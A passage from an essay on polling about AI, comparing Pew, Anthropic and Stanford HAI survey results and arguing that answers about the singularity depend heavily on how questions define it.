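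Pew's question offers only three answers. When people can talk freely, their opinions look less settled. In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to talk with tens of thousands of users of its Claude models in 159 countries. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that hope and alarm tended to coexist within the same person rather than divide people into camps. One Israeli lawyer used AI to review contracts but feared losing the ability to read without it. Claude users aren't typical of the public, but the 37% who told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited may have similarly mixed feelings.

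Anthis and colleagues give a fuller account of how people reason about AI, though their participants were specialists. They recruited AI professionals from the attendance lists of LinkedIn events, so the participants were probably more engaged with the field than most of their peers. They conducted 57 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with 44 people, 13 of whom took part in both rounds.

The professionals described four difficulties: keeping up with new information, talking about AI with colleagues, friends and family, deciding who is responsible for its effects on society, and trading off competing goals. Anthis and colleagues argue that people choose how to describe AI partly to deal with these difficulties. A developer might tell a worried relative that AI is only a tool, then tell a colleague that its abilities emerge in ways nobody designed. A pollster who asked the developer to choose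 between "tool" and "mind" would record only one of these descriptions.

Even people with an average of nine years in the field find it hard to keep up. Podcast listeners therefore probably struggle to distinguish between AGI, superintelligence and the singularity, though the interviews did not test this.

### When the question supplies the definition

None of the polling figures above comes from a question that named the singularity. Pollsters usually ask about something more concrete, so the answers are clearer but are not about the singularity itself.

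"Nobel-level discovery" is a good example. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. A respondent had to decide whether AI or its developers had made that discovery. The question also concerned what AI would be *able* to do, and AI might have that ability years before it made an actual discovery. Anthropic's survey took place before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so one person might think these results had already met the standard while another was still waiting for a cure for a disease.

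Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of event. Stanford HAI reports that the public expects generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030. In Anthropic's survey, workers thought on average that AI could cover 28% of their own hours by the same year. The first question is about what will happen in workplaces and the second is about what AI could do, so the first estimate can be lower even though helping with work requires less of AI than doing it. A person may think that AI could do much of a job but that the employer will take years to let it.

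A poll on the singularity would face a severe form of this problem. One of the three news stories about Altman in 2026 defined it as AI improving itself, another as change too fast for people to follow, and the third as AI escaping human control. A person might think that AI companies already use AI to improve AI, feel left behind by the pace of change, and trust engineers to keep control. That person would say yes to the first two definitions and no to the third. Pollsters using different definitions could therefore question the same people on the same day and disagree about whether the public believes in the singularity.

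If a survey left "singularity" undefined, the answers would still depend on definitions, because respondents would supply their own from Kurzweil, a film or a headline. A better survey would first ask people what they think the word means, then randomly assign each person one of several definitions and ask whether and when they expect that event. Differences between the groups would show how much of the apparent belief came from the wording.

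Such a survey would also need a clear "don't know" option. Only 1% of Pew's respondents didn't answer its question about AI in daily life, which most people have encountered. But few people have had reason to form a view on superintelligence, and those who must choose between "likely" and "unlikely" may make one up.
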